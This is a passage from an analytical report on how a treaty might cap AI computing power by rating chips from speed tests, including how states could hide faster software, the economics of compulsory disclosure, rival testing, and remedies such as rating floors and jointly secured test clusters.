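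A minimum test duration excludes short bursts at a speed the chip cannot sustain. Sinha and colleagues chose matrices large enough for the power controls to settle before a multiplication ended. A treaty might require a much longer run, such as an hour, so that the whole system heats up.

Many published records would fail that condition. Of the seven fastest training times that Nvidia listed in June 2026, six were under ten minutes, including one of 0.4 minutes on 512 chips. Testers could lengthen the runs by using fewer chips or a larger model, but they would then be measuring a different system.

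Random selection and a minimum duration would probably do the most to make a rating representative. But if the purpose is to limit break-out, stricter conditions are not always better. Nvidia's summary of its November results mentions unverified reruns in which newer software made Rubin faster on three of the tests. If only verified results counted, the rating would omit that extra speed, even though owners with the new software could already use it.

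## What states and chip makers would test, hide or publish

A test record can replace an inspection only if outsiders can watch the tests and the owner won't rely on anything it hasn't tested. Both conditions are much less likely to hold for chips than for missiles. A long-range missile flies for up to half an hour in open sky, where outsiders can watch it, while an engineer can measure an AI chip's speed in a locked room in about a second and start using a faster program the same day.

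### Tests that no outsider sees

The Congressional Budget Office noted that flight tests are the only missile tests that show parts of the payload to the other side. Testing an AI chip is more like laboratory work on a missile, because nothing leaves the building for radar to track and the chip does not have to transmit its results.

Multiplying two 16,384-by-16,384 matrices takes about 8.8 trillion operations. An H100 running at its theoretical peak would finish in roughly a hundredth of a second, and could do a hundred repeats in about a second. Those repeats would probably look like ordinary work even on a power meter inside the building.

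A state could repeatedly measure how fast a new program runs on a chip without giving outsiders any chance to notice. Missile tests are harder to hide, because an observer who missed one flight of a missile carrying a new load could catch a later one.

### Trusting a result without a flight

Each missile test uses up a missile, and a payload that fails in war cannot be tried again. But an engineer can test a new chip program on numbers whose product is already known, and go back to the old program if the answers differ.

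The equipment is ordinary too. *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* compares its own code with Huawei's library on servers with unmodified 910B chips, using a timing tool that Huawei supplies with its software.

Some gains take longer to prove. A state would need a long training run before it trusted a new method of 4-bit training, for example. But it could do that run in private, and if the method worked, the run would also produce a trained model it could use.

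The maximum number of warheads tested on a missile served as an upper limit on its load, but the highest speed outsiders have seen a chip reach is only a lower limit on the speed its owner can get from it.

### What outsiders could still learn

Huawei's chips show how much outsiders can learn from data sheets, published papers, purchased chips and teardowns.

A data sheet usually gives a chip's theoretical peak, in whichever number format makes the chip look best. In March 2026 Huawei launched the Atlas 350, an accelerator card built on the Ascend 950PR. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*, the company claimed a 4-bit throughput of 1,560 trillion operations per second, 2.87 times the figure for Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. TrendForce attributes the comparison to Zhang Dixuan, the head of Huawei's Ascend business.

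The H20 belongs to the same generation as the H100, which has no 4-bit units, so Huawei was probably comparing two different formats. Outsiders can still use the data sheet to estimate the card's maximum speed at 4 bits, but not how close any program has come to it.

Photographs can reveal some of a chip's design. Epoch AI concluded from a purported image of the 950PR that the chip's memory sits too far from the processor dies to be high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked kind used on most leading AI chips.

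Papers that report measured speeds can disagree even about a chip's theoretical peak. *AscSpMM* gives the 910B3's 16-bit peak as 313 trillion operations per second. *AscendFHE* (2026), a study of computing on encrypted data, gives 295 trillion, a figure taken from Huawei's software toolkit. If the chip has 20 cores that each complete 8,192 operations per cycle, the two figures differ only in clock speed, with 1.91 billion cycles per second for the higher and 1.80 billion for the lower. A cap on total peak speed that allowed a state one million of these chips at the lower figure would allow only about 942,000 at the higher one.

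Papers can also settle doubts about what a figure covers. *Ascend to Science*, by researchers at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, states that its peak figure for the 910C covers one of the chip's two dies, which confirms that the speed it reports measuring was for half a chip. The researchers caution that their results depend on how mature Huawei's software is, so a later program might run faster.

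Anyone who obtains a chip can measure its speed without the maker's help, but may not have the best software. The 910B researchers left out programs written with the tool Triton-Ascend because they ran far more slowly than Huawei's library. A foreign laboratory that had only this tool would badly underestimate the chip. Buyers may also get a slower version of the chip. The H100 card used for *AscendFHE* has a 16-bit peak of 756 trillion operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for the fastest H100.

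Taking a chip apart shows how it is built. TechInsights (2025), a company that does these teardowns, obtained a 910C and finished its first analyses in August 2025, but released them only to subscribers. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the 910C found processor dies made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from two South Korean companies.

Outsiders can learn something about an AI chip by examining a phone chip made with the same manufacturing process. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, June 2026) examined a Huawei phone processor made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. According to Epoch AI, SMIC uses the same process for the Ascend 950 AI chip. The phone processor's finest wires were about 10 percent closer together than those in Intel's latest laptop chips, a comparison the article itself calls cherry-picked. SMIC's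 process trails Intel's by 38 percent in transistor density, according to Tom's Hardware's *SemiAnalysis opens its own chip teardown lab*. Density helps outsiders estimate how many arithmetic units fit on a die, but it gives them no information about the software that runs on those units.

Governments can make such work harder. China put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity" list in October 2025, according to the news aggregator Particle.news.

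Outsiders are more likely to work out a chip's theoretical peak than its highest demonstrated throughput. The peak depends on the arithmetic units, which stay the same after the chip leaves the factory and can be studied by anyone with a sample. The demonstrated figure comes from running the fastest program, which only a few engineers may have seen.

### How disclosure uses up an allowance

Suppose a state owns one million identical chips and is exactly at its ceiling. Its engineers then write a program that runs 10 percent faster. If the state discloses the result, the rating of every chip rises by 10 percent, and the state may keep

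1,000,000 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 909,000 chips

That is a cut of 9.1 percent. The remaining chips are 10 percent faster, so the state has the same usable computing power as before. If it hides the result, it keeps all one million chips and has 10 percent more computing power.

Many gains help only some of the work. A faster 4-bit program does nothing for a model that needs 16-bit numbers, for example. If the gain is *g* and a share *s* of the chips do work that benefits from it, the state's usable computing power, compared with what it had before, is

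hidden: 1 + (*s* × *g*)

disclosed: (1 + (*s* × *g*)) ÷ (1 + *g*)

If a software improvement makes only a fifth of a state's chips 10 percent faster, disclosing it leaves the state with 1.02 ÷ 1.10, or 92.7 percent, of its former computing power, a loss of 7.3 percent.

| | Chips kept | Usable power if the gain helps all the work | Usable power if it helps a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | 100 | 100 | 100 |
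| Gain hidden | 100 | 110 | 102 |
| Gain disclosed | 90.9 | 100 | 92.7 |

Disclosure still has some benefits. Running 909,000 chips takes less electricity than running a million, and a state that is still building up its stock can buy fewer. A state well below its ceiling can also disclose some gains without giving up any chips. If it is at 80 percent of the ceiling, disclosing a 25 percent gain would bring it up to the ceiling, leaving no room to add more chips.

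Each state has an incentive to hide a gain in computing power, whether or not the other hides its own. Suppose two states each have 100 units of computing power, the most the treaty allows, and both find a 10 percent gain that helps all their work. If both disclose it, each stays at 100. If only one hides it, that state has 110 and the other has 100. If both hide it, each has 110, which is more than the ceiling was meant to allow.

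A hidden gain could be large. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will nominally equal 880,000 H100s, so software that improved them all by 10 percent would add the equivalent of about 88,000. That is roughly the computing power of eight or nine of the smallest data centres that Koopmanschap and Barten estimate satellites can reliably detect, and adding it would involve no construction that satellites could detect.

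### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A treaty could require states to disclose their results, but economists have found that such requirements can discourage people from gathering information. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguished between sellers and buyers and found that compulsory disclosure works well in his model when applied to sellers. According to a summary published by Harvard Law School, sellers who may keep silent investigate too much, because they can use good news to raise the price and withhold bad news.

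Buyers may need to be free to keep what they know secret. If a mining company had to tell a farmer about the ore under his field before buying the land, the farmer would charge for the ore, and the company would have little reason to look for it. Similarly, a state at its ceiling benefits from finding a faster program only if it can keep the finding secret.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, studied firms that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. An invented example follows their model. A product is either harmless or does 4 units of harm to its buyer, with equal probability. Buyers pay less when they expect more harm, and the firm's profit is

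((10 − expected harm) ÷ 2)²

The firm earns 25 if buyers know the product is harmless and 9 if they know it is harmful. When disclosure is compulsory, buyers expect an untested product to do an average harm of 2, so the firm earns 16. Testing raises its average profit to 17, halfway between 25 and 9, so the test is worth 1 to the firm.

If disclosure is voluntary, a firm with a bad result keeps quiet. Suppose half of the silent firms haven't tested their products and the other half are hiding bad results. Buyers then expect a harm of 3 from any silent firm's product, so a silent firm earns 12.25. A firm that tests earns 25 after a good result and 12.25 after a bad one, or 18.6 on average, so the test is now worth about 6.4. A firm would pay 3 for the test if it could hide a bad result, but not if it had to disclose the result.

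Polinsky and Shavell found that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure gives buyers all the information firms have. Voluntary disclosure gives firms more reason to test, so buyers learn of more good results, though they still don't learn of the bad ones.

If a state under a ceiling on computing power had to disclose every gain in chip speed, it would probably spend less on faster software. A general improvement would save it some electricity and hardware but add no computing power, and a narrow one would force it to give up chips.

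Some of the model's conditions fit chips better than others. One condition is that buyers must think a silent firm may not have tested its product. If they knew that every firm had tested, they would take silence as a sign of danger, and firms with moderately good results would publish them to avoid suspicion. States usually meet this condition, because outsiders cannot tell whether a state has found a faster program or never looked for one.

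Compulsory disclosure also requires an authority that can sometimes find out what a firm knows. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a government can issue subpoenas and make people testify under oath. A treaty body would have these powers over a government only if the parties granted them. A duty to disclose would therefore discourage testing mainly in countries where courts, journalists or employees might expose a secret result, while other states could test freely and hide the results.

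Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm its product does, however careful it was. Buyers know they will be compensated, so they do not need to know the risk, and making disclosure compulsory changes nothing. Rating chips at their theoretical peak would have a similar effect. If no speed test could change a chip's rating, its owner would lose nothing by publishing the results.

Oren Bar-Gill and Ariel Porat argue in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* that compulsory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome when owners know more than buyers even before investigating. A chip maker nearly always knows more about its chips than a foreign inspector does.

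Supporters of a ceiling might welcome less research into faster software, since they want computing power to grow more slowly. But less research would also mean higher electricity bills for hospitals, universities and everyone else who uses the same chips.

### What owners, makers and researchers would do

No treaty has tried this rule on chips, so its effects on behaviour are a matter of inference.

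A state at its ceiling would have reason to test its chips in private and show inspectors an ordinary program instead of its fastest one. This would be hard to expose, because honest programmers also write slow code. If inspectors later found the faster program, the state could claim that its engineers had only just written it.

The state would also want some control over publication. Suppose the best public result for one 910C die had been 300 trillion operations per second before Pengcheng Laboratory reported 324 trillion. Its paper would have raised the chip's demonstrated rating by 8 percent, and a state at its ceiling with one million 910Cs would have had to give up about 74,000 of them. The state could prevent this by reviewing papers before publication, but its own engineers would then learn less from one another.

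If chips were rated by their demonstrated speed, makers could keep advertising high theoretical peaks without having their chips rated at those speeds, as long as nobody ran a program that reached them. Huawei, for example, could list 1,560 trillion operations per second on the Atlas 350's data sheet and publish no measured speed.

Makers might also spend more on memory and links and less on arithmetic units, because customers in a state at its ceiling would want the most useful work for each unit of rating. Suppose a chip is rated at 1,000 trillion operations per second for matrix multiplication but sustains only 500 trillion in training. If more memory raised the training speed to 600 trillion, the customer would get 20 percent more work under the same ceiling.

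Independent researchers usually want to publish, and a government can do little to stop those who work abroad. A paper can reveal a program's speed without stating it. If researchers report that their program is 30 percent faster than the maker's library, anyone with the library and a chip can measure the library's speed and calculate the program's.

As of September 2026, Malaysia was evaluating Huawei's 910C for a national AI programme, although the company said strong demand in China would limit its expansion abroad. Foreign buyers' motives would depend on whether the treaty bound them. A buyer bound by the treaty would share the maker's interest in a low rating. One outside it would have no allowance to protect, and might publish its tests to compare suppliers or bargain over price. Huawei could make secrecy a condition of sale, but this would get harder to enforce with each new customer.

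Widely sold chips would probably be rated close to their real limits, because many people could test them. Chips that never left their owner's data centres would keep lower ratings relative to their limits. Rating chips by demonstrated performance could therefore reward states and companies for secrecy.

### When a rival runs the test

A rival could test a country's AI chips, which was not possible with the missiles covered by the treaties. The United States could not have obtained a Soviet SS-18 and flown it with 14 reentry vehicles to raise the Soviet count. But it could buy a few dozen Ascend chips through a third country and have its best programmers work on them. China could do the same with Nvidia's chips far more easily, since it can buy some of them under licence.

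This would partly correct the incentive to hide, because the owner could conceal only the gains that a rival's programmers failed to find. Those programmers would start at a disadvantage, though. *Ascend to Science* explains that Huawei's chips need more explicit instructions than Nvidia's about where to put data, so engineers often have to restructure a program instead of translating it.

Rivals that want to do damage would also have a motive to look for speed records that don't help with the owner's real work. If a published program speeds up all of that work by 10 percent, the owner's total computing power stays the same. When a program helps none of it, because it uses a number format with too few bits for real models or runs on a single unusually good chip, the owner loses the full 9.1 percent of its computing power.

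A rival could do more damage by publishing a speed without the program that achieved it. The owner would then lose 9.1 percent even if the gain was useful, at least until its own engineers discovered the method. A treaty could prevent this by counting a rival's result only if the rival hands over the program and a neutral laboratory repeats the test. But few governments would want to give their best code to a competitor, so this condition would also deter honest tests.

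A rival that owns the same type of chip would raise its own total too, but it might accept this if the chip is a smaller share of its computing power. If the type makes up 40 percent of one state's computing power and 10 percent of its rival's, rating it 10 percent higher adds 4 percent to the state's total and only 1 percent to the rival's.

People would argue about the motives for testing, as with the Trident II flights. A laboratory might test a foreign chip because customers want to know its speed, but the owner's government might still see the test as an attempt to reduce its allowance.

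### Remedies and their costs

A floor based on the chip's design would reduce the benefit of hiding its best test results, as START I's 40 percent floor did for missiles. Suppose a chip has a theoretical peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second and has reached 600 trillion in public tests and 800 trillion in secret ones. Without a floor, the chip is rated at 600 trillion, and its owner has a third more computing power than the rating. With a floor at 75 percent of the peak, the chip is rated at 750 trillion, and the owner has less than 7 percent more.

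A high floor disadvantages owners of chips with poor software. It also requires trustworthy design figures. One way to check them is to compare a scanned chip's layout with its declared design, but Baker and colleagues list this among the problems that researchers still have to solve. Even so, a high floor probably does more than any other single remedy, because it doesn't depend on detecting secret tests.

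If ratings stopped changing on an agreed cut-off date, researchers would have no reason to hide later results, because publishing faster programs would no longer reduce the number of chips their government was allowed. Before that date, every owner would have a strong reason to keep its best results secret. If software improved by 10 percent a year after the cut-off, the same chips would do 61 percent more work after five years under an unchanged ceiling. Negotiators could lower the ceiling on a fixed schedule to compensate, but this would penalise a state whose software improved more slowly than they had assumed.

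A ban on running chips above their rating would make it illegal to use a hidden gain, as well as to conceal it. If the limit applied to average speed, the owner of a chip that was 10 percent too fast could comply by leaving it idle for a little over two hours a day. But inspectors would have to monitor the chips all the time.

One of several proposals, from Scher and Thiergart, is a secure processor that sits beside each accelerator and monitors its activity. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues' doubts about power meters and on-chip logs also apply to this device. Owners would also have to let foreign-approved equipment into their most sensitive data centres.

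States could instead promise not to conceal test results, just as SALT II barred each side from withholding missile test signals that the other needed to verify compliance. A chip test emits no such signal, so enforcement would depend on people disclosing violations. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews fairly simple to set up, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

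Suppose each person who knows about a secret program has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independent of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is about 10 percent if five people know and 64 percent if fifty do. A small team could keep a fast program in reserve for break-out, but a state that used it every day across many data centres would have to tell more people about it.

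The promise would need narrow wording, because engineers time programs constantly and could not report every run. States might declare, once a year, only the best rate in each number format. A broader duty would expose more trade secrets and discourage more testing.

The two sides could also test chips together. Inspectors would choose samples from a data centre, each side would run its own program on them, and the faster valid result would set the rating. The owner could still withhold its fastest program, but submitting slow code could not push the rating below the rival's valid result.

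Both sides would want to hide their code from each other. Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. Such a cluster could perhaps run each program and release only its speed and whether its answers were correct. Scher and Thiergart call such jointly trusted equipment "a tall order". They argue that more physical access can often make up for missing technology, so states that cannot build a secure cluster might accept inspectors in the room instead.

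A required test covers only the conditions it specifies. Polinsky and Shavell mention that American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. An agreed test for accelerators would have the same limitation. If it covered only 8-bit matrix multiplication, engineers could openly improve 4-bit training without having to report it.
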